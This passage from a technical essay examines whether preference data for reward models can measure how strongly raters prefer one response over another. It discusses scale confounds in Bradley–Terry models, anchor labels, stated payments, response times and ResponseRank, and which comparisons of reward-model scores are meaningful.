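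Some economists have defended a rule of this kind on principle. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest perceptible increase in pleasure as a unit with the same value for everyone. But this gives someone who notices finer differences between wines more say over which wine is chosen, and it isn't obvious that they enjoy it more.

Another convention gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. It gives the same range to someone who cares intensely about the outcome and someone who hardly cares at all. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't determine how people's utility scales compare either, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 gives the same total. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. An analyst who disagrees has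 to specify an observation that could, and choice rates alone are not enough.

### A free multiplier for each prompt

The same difficulty arises when a developer adds up utilities over prompts. Under the logistic model with one noise level, all prompts share a unit. But this depends on how utility enters the formula. Theorem 3.4 of Zhao and colleagues considers a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, in which one skill's response beats another's with probability

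P = u(i)/(u(i) + u(j)).

A response with utility 0.9 beats one with utility 0.3 in 75% of comparisons, and so does a response with utility 0.09 against one with utility 0.03. Choice rates depend only on the ratios between utilities within a prompt, so multiplying all the utilities on one prompt by the same positive number leaves the rates unchanged.

For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, the theorem guarantees that there are utilities under which the best reachable model is better than the trained one by a factor of at least order |S|, the number of skills. As before, prompts must far outnumber skills and internal representations.

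A simple case shows how the free multiplier can make the trained model perform badly. Suppose there are 100 skills and the model can't tell the prompts apart. The prompts form 100 equal groups, each with its own favourite skill, which beats any other skill 99.99% of the time. Under any algorithm, the trained model uses some skill at most 1% of the time. Now let the prompts that favour this neglected skill have utilities of 1 for it and 0.0001 for the rest, and let all the utilities on the other prompts be a million times smaller. The choice rates don't change. On the prompts that favour the neglected skill, the trained model gets an average utility of about 0.01, while a model that always used that skill would get 1, almost 100 times as much.

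For error-free choices, the bound was only of order √|S|, even though noisy choices carry more information. The two bounds differ because they allow different utilities. The earlier bound holds even if each prompt's utilities sum to 1, which would fix the multipliers. Here, utilities need only lie between 0 and 1, and Zhao and colleagues build cases in which some prompts are inherently harder than others.

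The linear formula is the ratio form of the logistic model, so the two fit exactly the same choice rates. A developer who uses the usual logistic formula to get a unit shared across prompts is therefore making an assumption that no set of comparisons can test. Zhao and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry noise models mostly unverifiable.

### Fixing the unit with two anchors

One way out is to ask raters something other than which response is better. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. The quality that a rater perceives is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the rater picks whichever response has the higher draw. The probability of picking the first response is

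P = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their first proposition is the confound in this setting: multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number changes no probability, and neither does adding a constant to the means. In fact there is more freedom than that. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so a flexible model could use a different multiplier for every prompt. With three responses to a prompt, the model also has four unknowns left after we choose a zero and a unit, but only three choice rates to determine them.

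The remedy is to ask whether each response clears two fixed bars, τ₁ and the higher τ₂, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal scale that correspond to these probabilities. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂, which gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With the bars at 0 and 1, three responses might look like this:

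| Response | Clears the lower bar | Clears the higher bar | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

B and C have the same mean, 0.5 below A's. But A beats B in 64% of comparisons and C in only 59%, because raters differ more about C. A model with a fixed noise level would therefore give C a higher mean than B.

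The solution gets its cardinal information from absolute judgments and uses no comparisons. Its unit is the distance between the thresholds raters apply, so prompts share a unit only if raters apply the same thresholds to all of them. If raters are more lenient about poems than about medical advice, the two kinds of prompt have different scales again.

Existing datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with the Skywork reward model or with one of two DeepSeek-V4 models as a judge, and set the bars at a low and a high quantile of the scores. Each response thus received one fixed pair of labels, but the proof requires the probability that it clears each bar. The fitted spread may partly measure how hard the scorer's labels are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

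They trained reward models on four datasets with several annotators per comparison and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy was 79.4% for the ordinary logistic model, 78.7% for the mean-and-spread model without anchors, and between 79.9% and 83.8% for the three versions with anchors. On the MultiPref dataset, the figures were 71.7%, 73.2%, and between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, however, one of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the logistic model's 59.3%.

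The anchors also weakened the correlation between the predicted means and spreads, and the anchored models held up better when the researchers used them to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit. But none of the baselines had the anchor labels, which add other models' judgments. The gains could come from this extra supervision as well as from a better separation of quality and noise.

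### Known margins

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to fix a prompt's scale with labels that say how much better the chosen response is. In their model, each prompt has its own noise level q. They turn the strength labels 1, 2 and 3 into margins in units of utility. Each comparison then has the score

t = (gap − margin)/q.

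Suppose we know the margins and these scores, but not the gaps or q. With one comparison, any q is possible, since a suitable gap will produce the same score. With three responses A, B and C, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and this can fix q. For example, let the gap be 2 from A to B and 1 from B to C, so that it is 3 from A to C, and let q be 2.

| Margins (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Scores | Gaps needed if q were 4 |
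|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 3, 1, 4 |

In the first row, a noise level of 4 is impossible because gaps of 3 and 1 would have to add up to 5. In the second row, the gaps of 3 and 1 add up to the required 4, so we can't tell the two noise levels apart. Theorem 4.1 of Khorasani and colleagues gives the general condition. The scores determine q and the compared gaps exactly when there is no way to assign one number to each response so that every margin is the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. In the second row, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C gives every margin, so the margins can be absorbed into the utility gaps and provide no independent measure of scale.

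Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their data fall far short of what the theorem requires. Strength labels don't supply the scores that the theorem takes as given, and most prompts have too few comparisons. If records that compare a response with itself are excluded, the condition holds for none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts in their training data and for 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts.

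The theorem also needs margins in units of utility. If a rater says "much better" when they are very sure, the margin is in units of noise, and the score becomes gap/q − margin. Doubling the gaps and q then leaves the score unchanged, whatever the margins are. To find out what the labels mean, Khorasani and colleagues checked how often one HelpSteer3 annotator's choice matched the others' when the others were unanimous. Agreement was 96.4% when the others reported weak preferences and 100% when they reported strong ones. This suggests the labels are informative, but Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't distinguish a larger gap from one that is larger relative to the noise.

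In practice, Khorasani and colleagues fit one network that predicts a scale for every prompt from its features, and they keep the scale between ½ and 2. With Llama-3.1-8B and 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, the best version beat standard DPO in 65.3% of comparisons, as judged by the Skywork reward model. The same method with a constant scale won 56.6%. These results, from a single training seed, suggest that a scale for each prompt helps training, but Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures the raters' noise. It can also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it, and they prove that in some cases a prompt gets a larger scale only because its responses vary more in length.

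## Which further measurements reveal strength of preference?

Choice rates alone can't separate strong preferences from careful judgment. One way to get more information is to have raters judge responses against two fixed bars, as Fang and colleagues did. A researcher can also ask raters whether they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, ask what they would pay for the better response, or measure how long they take to choose.

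### Comparing gaps directly

Suppose we ask a rater whether w is better than x by more than y is better than z. Alt, in 1936, and Suppes and Muriel Winet, in 1955, built their theories on answers to questions like this. The 1971 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky has a standard version, with five conditions:

1. Ordering: the rater can rank all gaps, and the ranking is transitive.
2. Reversal: if moving from x up to w is at least as large a gain as moving from z up to y, then moving back from w to x is at least as large a loss as moving back from y to z.
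3. Concatenation: if A beats B by at least as much as D beats E, and B beats C by at least as much as E beats G, then A beats C by at least as much as D beats G.
4. Solvability: if one gap is smaller than another, some option divides the larger gap so that one part equals the smaller gap.
5. The Archimedean condition: enough copies of any gap, however small, add up to more than any other gap.

If a rater's ranking of the gaps between options satisfies the axioms for difference measurement, there is a utility function whose differences rank the gaps in the same order. Among functions that represent the gaps by differences, it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so it is an interval scale. To estimate it, we take a small gap as the unit and lay equal copies end to end, starting from the least preferred option, C. If B lies between the ends of the 7th and 8th copies and A between the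 ends of the 10th and 11th, then B is between 64% and 80% of the way from C to A. With a unit a tenth as large, B might lie between the ends of the 72nd and 73rd copies and A between the ends of the 103rd and 104th, which narrows the range to between 69% and 71%.

Köbberling catalogued such systems in 2006. Baccelli and Mongin explain that the usual approach today is to replace solvability with stronger assumptions about the set of options. They also point out that Suppes and Winet's own axioms treat a move from x to y as equal to the move back. That makes sense for distances, but it implies that a person is indifferent between gaining something and losing it. The 1971 version has the reversal condition instead.

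Debreu's theorem on noisy choice starts from the same kind of ranking, obtained from choice frequencies. In the earlier example with five responses, finding out which of two gaps was larger could take about 7,000 comparisons of each pair. A rater who can compare gaps without error gives the same information in one answer, however noisy their ordinary choices are.

Gap comparisons can also link prompts. Asking which of two improvements matters more would distinguish the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof.

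### Can a gap comparison be a choice?

In 1935, Allen objected that choices provide no evidence about whether one preference is stronger than another. Suppes and Winet replied with the example of a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer. She may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice shows which exchange she values more.

She faces an ordinary choice if both exchanges are improvements, but an experimenter has to force her to accept one if both are for the worse. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this disqualifies the answer, since laboratory experiments routinely impose artificial choices. They add that the reversal condition makes forcing unnecessary, because we can infer how she ranks two losses from how she ranks the corresponding gains. They think this is the only choice-based method Suppes considered that measures differences in preference,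 because its axioms are about such differences from the start.

The housewife's choice between exchanges is really a choice between two bundles, a waffle iron with a waxer and a toaster with a blender. If she uses the toaster and blender together to make breakfast, that bundle may be worth more to her than the sum of its parts, and we can't infer from her choice which exchange is the larger improvement on its own. The method therefore works only if the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of its items.

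For language models, Whitfill and Slocum's axioms imply that utilities add across prompts. A developer who chooses between two models, each of which improves one of two answers, is therefore comparing two differences in utility. The housewife's problem is thus easier to avoid with prompts than with appliances. There is less evidence that people can answer such questions consistently. In 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiments that had tried to measure utility differences this way.

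### Paying for a better response

Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much the housewife would pay, or how long she would work, for each exchange. Whitfill and Slocum applied the first idea to language models by asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the response they preferred instead of the other one.

They use the answers to fit a reward model, minimising the squared error between its score gaps and the payments. A payment of 5 on one prompt then counts as much as five payments of 1 on others. They prove in Theorem 4.2 that with payments for every pair of responses on every prompt, maximising the fitted reward gives the most preferred feasible model. The theorem assumes that each dollar adds the same utility, which can fail even when money is separable from the responses. It also concerns one person's preferences, so if labellers supply the payments, they have to value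 improvements as the developer does.

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, covers over 25,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in labelling. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each label take 6–10% longer. Only one person labelled each training pair, and on a small separate set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

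The labellers never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues to argue that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Overstatement would not affect the ratios if everyone doubled every amount, but it would distort them if people exaggerated large amounts more than small ones. The dataset also mixes two units, since some labellers valued improvements in money and others valued them relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

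### Dividing by each labeller's spread

To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for every prompt. Here each labeller has a different constant and labels different pairs, so the division can change how improvements on different prompts compare.

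Suppose one labeller sees only spelling corrections and names amounts with a standard deviation of $1, while another sees only medical corrections and names amounts with a standard deviation of $100. If we divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a typical spelling correction counts as much as a typical medical one. Assigning pairs at random would prevent this, but the division would still give equal weight to a labeller who cares a lot about response quality and one who hardly cares. It assumes that everyone's utility gaps have the same spread, much like the convention of scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1.

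### Do the payments refute the Bradley–Terry model?

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower. They infer that payments contain information about strength of preference that the Bradley–Terry model does not recover from choices.

We should expect a model trained on payments to predict them better than a model trained on choices, and squared error also depends on the unit. Suppose the payments have a variance of 1 and each model's predicted gaps have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The payment model learns the best scale and has an error of 0.75. If the choice model's gaps are three times as large, its error is 1.75. The payment model's error is then 57% lower, even though the two models agree on the ratio of any two gaps. A better test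 would compare correlations, or rescale the choice model's gaps to fit the payments before comparing errors.

Whitfill and Slocum's second argument is that the payments, pooled over all pairs, are more peaked than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, which they count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. However, the model restricts only how judgments of the same pair vary. How gaps vary from pair to pair depends on which pairs are in the dataset. A dataset of nearly identical responses would have payments close to zero, and one that matches good answers with useless ones would have large payments, even if the raters followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly in both. Because each training pair has only one label, these data can't show how judgments of a single pair vary.

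### Does training on payments help?

In the most relevant experiment, labellers chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. They also judged the three pairs of responses separately and put a price on each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether training on the prices or on the pairwise choices alone would favour the model the labeller preferred overall.

| Training data | All 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
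|---|---|---|
| Payments | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Choices alone | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because either answer counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent. The results are good evidence that payments for separate improvements add up to something like an overall preference. This evidence has two weaknesses: the same people supplied both the payments and the overall judgments, and Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs before expanding one with promising results.

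In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact gaps in place of human payments. Training the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B on these gaps gave a mean reward 50% higher than training on choices. That shows how much strength information could help if it were free of error. With the human payments, the differences were smaller:

| Measure | Choices alone | Payments |
|---|---|---|
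| Ranks the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Weighting by payment favours the model trained on payments, so Claude's weights are a more independent check. The gains on important differences and losses on style are what one would hope for. But Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and the style percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine pairs. The results also change a lot with the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the payment model leads by 65.0% to 50.0% on the first measure, and with a strong one both models score 34.0%, which is worse than guessing. The two methods were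 about equal on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when two options are further apart. Psychologists have found this when people pick the larger of two numbers and when they pick the colour they prefer from two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity in place of assumptions about noise.

In this model, a rater who compares A with B perceives a utility gap equal to the true gap plus noise that averages to zero. The sign of the perceived gap determines the choice and its size determines the response time, with larger gaps giving shorter times. We don't need to know the exact relation between size and time, called the *chronometric function*, but it must be the same on every occasion.

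Their first theorem allows the noise to have any shape. Let p be the frequency with which the rater picks A, let F_A(t) be the share of A choices that take at most t seconds, and define F_B(t) in the same way. Then A's utility is at least as high as B's if, for every t,

F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)]·F_A(t).

If we multiply both sides by 1 − p, the inequality means that, for any time limit, A is chosen at least as often as B among the decisions made within it.

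| Time limit | A choices | B choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 20 |
| 8 seconds | 55 | 35 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

If A also leads at every time limit between these, A has the higher utility. Each time limit corresponds to a minimum size of perceived gap, so A's lead within every limit means that, for every v, gaps of at least v favour A at least as often as B. The average perceived gap is the difference between these two frequencies, added up over all v, so it can't be negative. Because the noise averages zero, the true gap can't be negative either.

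In the earlier example, the rater picks the worse response, B, 60% of the time. The rater perceives a gap of 1 between the responses when choosing B and a gap of 4 when choosing A, so the A choices are faster. If we count the choices from fastest to slowest, A leads at first and B leads by the end. We therefore can't use the theorem to conclude which response is better, but that is preferable to wrongly concluding from the 60% that B is.

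Averages over occasions need a common unit, as the example of the gambler with a changing attitude to risk showed. Here the unit comes from assuming that equal response times mean equal perceived gaps on every occasion. An analyst can't confirm that assumption from choices alone, but one who accepts it gives up little by using the theorem's cautious test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always passes the test when the noise is symmetric.

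### Ranking gaps when the noise varies

The second theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric for each pair, but its spread can differ between pairs. Suppose response J beats K 80% of the time and L 70% of the time.

1. The perceived gap between J and K is negative on 20% of occasions. By symmetry, it is more than twice the true gap on another 20%.
2. Those large gaps produce J's fastest wins. They are 20 of J's 80 wins out of every 100 comparisons, so they are the fastest quarter.
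3. The 25th percentile of J's winning times is therefore the time that corresponds to twice the true gap.

We use the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the winner's frequency. For J against L, p is 0.7, so we use 0.3/0.7, or about the 43rd percentile.

| Pair | J wins | Percentile of J's winning times | Time at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | 80% | 25th | 4 seconds |
| J and L | 70% | 43rd | 3 seconds |

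The shorter time for J against L means that the gap between J and L is larger than the gap between J and K, so K is better than L, even though nobody compared K with L. Under a Fechner model, L would be better than K, because J beats K more often than it beats L. Comparing mean or median times wouldn't work, since the right percentile of the response times to compare depends on the choice frequency.

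Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the theorem for pairs that share an option, but their proof shows that these percentiles rank the true utility gaps of any two pairs that each have a clear winner. The percentiles therefore give the same information as direct comparisons of gaps, so a rich enough set of options would fix an interval scale even if the noise level varied from pair to pair.

The third theorem adds the full Fechner assumption, that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, and predicts exact frequencies for new pairs. Suppose J beats L 90% of the time and K beats L 70% of the time. In 50 of every 100 comparisons between K and L, the perceived gap exceeds the true gap, and K wins. These are the fastest 50 of K's 70 wins, or 71%. If they all take at most 5 seconds, then a 5-second response corresponds to K's true lead over L. If 88% of J's wins over L are at least that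 fast, J should beat K in 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%, of comparisons. The logistic link makes the same prediction. If only 80% of J's wins were that fast, the response times would predict 72% while the logistic link would still predict 79%, and a direct comparison of J with K could show whether the logistic link is wrong.

### Fast choices about trivial differences

All three theorems require the whole distribution of response times for each pair, so raters have to judge the same pair many times. Datasets for reward models rarely include these repeated judgments. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, under symmetric noise that can take any value, the test from the first theorem still works when response times include random delays unrelated to the perceived gap. Reading time is harder to handle when we compare different pairs, because longer responses take longer to read regardless of the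 gap between them.

A more basic problem is that some differences are easy to notice but unimportant. A rater may spot a spelling mistake in two seconds but need a minute to check a dose in a medical answer. The model would then assign the larger utility gap to the spelling mistake. Existing evidence on preferences doesn't rule this out. The studies of gambles and delayed payments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite used a logistic model to estimate utility gaps from choices, so they show only that people are slow when their choices are close to even. To show that speed tracks strength of preference, we would need to measure the gaps in another way.

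### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a training method that needs only one judgment for each pair. It can use response times or any other signal that tends to rise or fall with strength of preference. The method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for instance by putting one annotator's comparisons together.
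2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, such as from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial last item with a score of zero.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps make these rankings as probable as possible.

The probability comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top and picks each item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the predicted gaps for two comparisons are 2 and 1, and the ranking also includes an item fixed at zero. The model puts the first comparison on top with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.67, and then puts the second above the zero item with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49, compared with about 0.22 if the two comparisons are swapped. Including the zero item makes training favour positive gaps, so the preferred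 response in each pair tends to score higher. With a single comparison in a group, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

A group can contain comparisons from different prompts, so the rankings link the units of utility across prompts, which ordinary preference data can't do without assumptions about noise. Kaufmann and colleagues describe their assumptions about the signal as minimal, and they don't specify how long a choice takes for a gap of a given size. But the Plackett–Luce model assumes a form for the errors, in which the probability that one comparison ranks above another is a logistic function of the difference between their gaps. This is a Fechner model applied to gaps instead of options.

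The response-time method aims to recover a utility function up to a positive linear transformation, and Suppes and Winet's theorem supports this aim. For the method to work, response times must reliably rank the true utility gaps, and the options must be rich enough for a scale, with approximate midpoints, gaps that add up consistently and no gap infinitely larger than another. Suppes and Winet compare the sizes of gaps and ignore their direction. This suits response times better than it suited their housewife example, because a response time reflects only the size of a gap and the choice supplies its direction.

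In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy or recovery of utility gaps with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times made it clearly worse, so the times themselves helped. In simulated control tasks, where differences in reward served as the signal, ResponseRank usually trained better agents, but with five runs per setting, most of the differences in performance were within the margin of error.

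The main test with human data used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one judgment per pair and scored them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, averaging over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
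| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random rankings. Their correlation with agreement among annotators was only −0.05, or −0.08 within a typical annotator's work, and they depended far more on text length. But MultiPref doesn't isolate decision time, because the recorded times also include rating separate qualities and writing justifications. Stated strength is the closest of these signals to a direct comparison of utility gaps, but its lead of 0.6 points over the Bradley–Terry model could be chance. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different strength label, which limited what the method could learn from these labels.

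Agreement worked best, but it draws on all four annotators' judgments, while the Bradley–Terry model used only one. To check whether the extra information explained the gain, Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley–Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities. That raised its score by only half a point, so the ranking method seems to use the information better. Agreement is still largely a choice frequency across people, with slight preferences counting half, so it can't distinguish a spelling correction from a medical one when all four annotators clearly prefer each correction.

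## Which statements about reward-model scores are meaningful?

Most preference datasets contain only choices, with no payments, response times or stated strengths of preference. A reward model fitted to these choices still gives each response a precise score, and developers compare, average and subtract these scores. Whether such a calculation is meaningful depends on which other scores would fit the same choices.

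Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and suppose that raters compare only responses to the same prompt. With unlimited data on a rich set of responses, the scores that fit equally well are

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + c(x),

where a is positive and c(x) is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Assuming the logistic link with a noise level of 1 fixes a at 1. If the link is unknown but the same everywhere, a can be any positive number. If the noise level may vary between prompts, each prompt has its own factor a(x).

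Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that users of such a model either normalise the scores or interpret them only through the comparisons and rankings they imply. A developer could, for example, set the average score on every prompt to zero. Scores can then be compared across prompts, but only because the developer has stipulated that the average response is equally good on every prompt.

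### Which assumptions each claim needs

| Claim | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A outscores B on the same prompt | Raters pick the better response more than half the time | No admissible change alters the order within a prompt |
| The gap A–B is twice the gap B–C on the same prompt | A known link, or enough responses to determine it, and one noise level for both pairs | c(x) cancels within each gap and a cancels in the ratio |
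| A gap on one prompt is twice a gap on another | The same, with one noise level for both prompts | Separate factors a(x) would not cancel |
| A score of 5 is twice as good as a score of 2.5 | A zero that is more than a convention, which comparisons can't supply | Adding 5 to the prompt's scores gives 10 and 7.5 |
| A response to one prompt outscores a response to another | Comparisons that link the two prompts | Each prompt has its own c(x) |
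| Policy 1 beats policy 2 on average over the same prompts | A known link, or enough responses to determine it, and one noise level for all prompts | c(x) enters both averages and cancels |
| Two reward models disagree by 3 points about A's score | A shared zero and a shared unit | Each model has its own c(x) |
| Two reward models disagree by 3 points about the gap A–B | The same link, and raters with the same noise level | c(x) cancels, but the unit must match |

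A developer can make the claim about the scores 5 and 2.5 meaningful by naming a reference response. If the reference scores 1, the two responses improve on it by 4 and 1.5, so the first improvement is about 2.7 times the second. This ratio compares gaps between scores.

The claim about policies depends heavily on the noise level being the same for every prompt. Suppose policy 1 leads by 3 points on one prompt and trails by 1 point on each of two others, for a total lead of 1 point. If the noise level on the first prompt is half that on the others, the true lead there is 1.5 points, and policy 2 is ahead by 0.5 in total. The claim doesn't need a common unit if policy 1 leads on every prompt. The constants don't cancel if the two averages come from different prompts, so a rising average score over successive batches of training prompts may reflect a change in the prompts.

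Under the logistic link with a noise level of 1, each point is a unit of log-odds. If two models disagree by 3 points about the gap A–B, their predicted odds differ by a factor of about 20. Gaps of 0 and 3 predict choice rates of 50% and 95%, which could be distinguished with a few dozen labels. Distinguishing gaps of 5 and 8, which predict rates of 99.3% and 99.97%, would take several hundred labels on the same pair.

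Different reward models can also have very different units. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold to decide when two responses' scores are close enough to count as equal. The threshold is 10 points for two Skywork models and 0.08 for ArmoRM, so a 3-point difference would be well within the Skywork threshold but more than 37 times the ArmoRM one.

### One label for each pair

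With unlimited data, a developer would know how often raters choose response A over response B. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, which is compatible with a choice rate of 60% or 99%, so the network's score gap for a pair comes mainly from other pairs with similar features. If raters chose a response with a working web link over one with a broken link in 80 out of 100 training pairs, the fitted gap for the next such pair should be near 1.39. That figure describes a class of pairs, and the network's features determine which pairs belong to it.

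The size of the gaps is even less certain when the labels are *separable*, meaning that some setting of the network gives the chosen response the higher score in every training pair. If the chosen response scores higher by g, the logistic loss for that pair is ln(1 + e^(−g)). This falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but never reaches zero. Once every pair is ordered correctly, doubling all the gaps always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores is best.

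Separable labels are common when a model has many features. In the simplest design that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of a language model's features, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of them. Such a score can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent. Training the rest of the network as well makes a perfect fit even easier.

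The length of training or the strength of a penalty on large gaps then determines how large the gaps become. In the left half of the table, the gap g for a single pair starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, 1/(1 + e^g). In the right half, training runs to the end with an added penalty of λg²/2.

| Training time, no penalty | Gap | Penalty strength λ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
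| 100 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.001 | 5.2 |

All six gaps come from the same label. Without a penalty, ten times as much training widens the gap by about 2.3 points, and so does repeating a pair ten times in the dataset.

Longer training can stretch score gaps by different factors, which changes their ratio as well as the unit. Suppose one pair occurs once in the data and another occurs ten times. At a training time of 100, their gaps are 4.6 and 6.9, a ratio of 1.5. At 10,000, they are 9.2 and 11.5, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio can also come from the formula for the score. If the score is a weight times the number of errors corrected, the gap for correcting three errors is always three times the gap for correcting one, although no label records that ratio.

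The loss does have a minimum if raters disagree about pairs that the network can't tell apart, and gaps can then reflect choice rates. Developers can also stop training when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest. This discourages excessive gaps, because a pair with a gap of 9 in the wrong direction has a loss of about 9, compared with 0.69 for a tie. Stopping early adjusts the overall size of the gaps, but the network largely determines their relative sizes.

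### Constants in ensembles

The constants c(x) also come from the training process. Suppose one feature is the length of the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in every comparison and the loss does not depend on its weight. If the other features are fixed, the weight keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce the same gaps but give a prompt's responses very different scores.

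This matters for an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that differ in random starting values or training data. A cautious developer might give each response the lowest of its scores, so that one model's overly high score can't push a bad response to the top. In the table, adding 5 to both of model 2's scores reverses the result.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Model 2 plus 5 | New lowest |
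|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

B has the higher minimum before the change and A has it afterward, even though model 2 fits every comparison exactly as well as before. Averaging the two models' scores avoids this problem, because A leads by 0.5 in both cases. The spread of the scores is also affected by constants, since two models that agree on every gap but differ by 5 in their constants would appear to disagree strongly about every response.

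Subtracting a reference response's score from each reward model's scores removes the constants. The spread then measures disagreement about how far each response is from the reference. The minimum still depends on which response is the reference, so a developer needs a reason for choosing one. With B as the reference, A scores 2 and −1, and B wins because its own score is always 0. With A as the reference, B scores −2 and 1, and A wins for the same reason. If the reference is the response that the current language model would give, a positive minimum means that every reward model scores the new response higher than the current one.

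### Rewards for whole sequences

Some tasks call for a reward at each step, such as each line of a mathematical solution, but raters usually compare complete attempts. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic choices between complete trajectories determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards of moves the agent can never reach. Unlike error-free comparisons of gambles, these choices fix the unit of reward, because the model specifies the noise level.

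Suppose an agent solves a problem in two steps, with a discount rate of 0.9.

| Rewards | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 |
| Shaped | 4.8 | −1 | 4.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 |

The shaped rewards come from a potential of 2 at the state between the steps and 0 at the start and end. They make the second step look harmful, but no comparison of complete solutions could rule them out.

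*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states that unlimited comparisons determine the returns of all possible sequences up to one additive constant, which is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. The comparisons don't justify treating the reward of a single step as a measurement of that step's quality.

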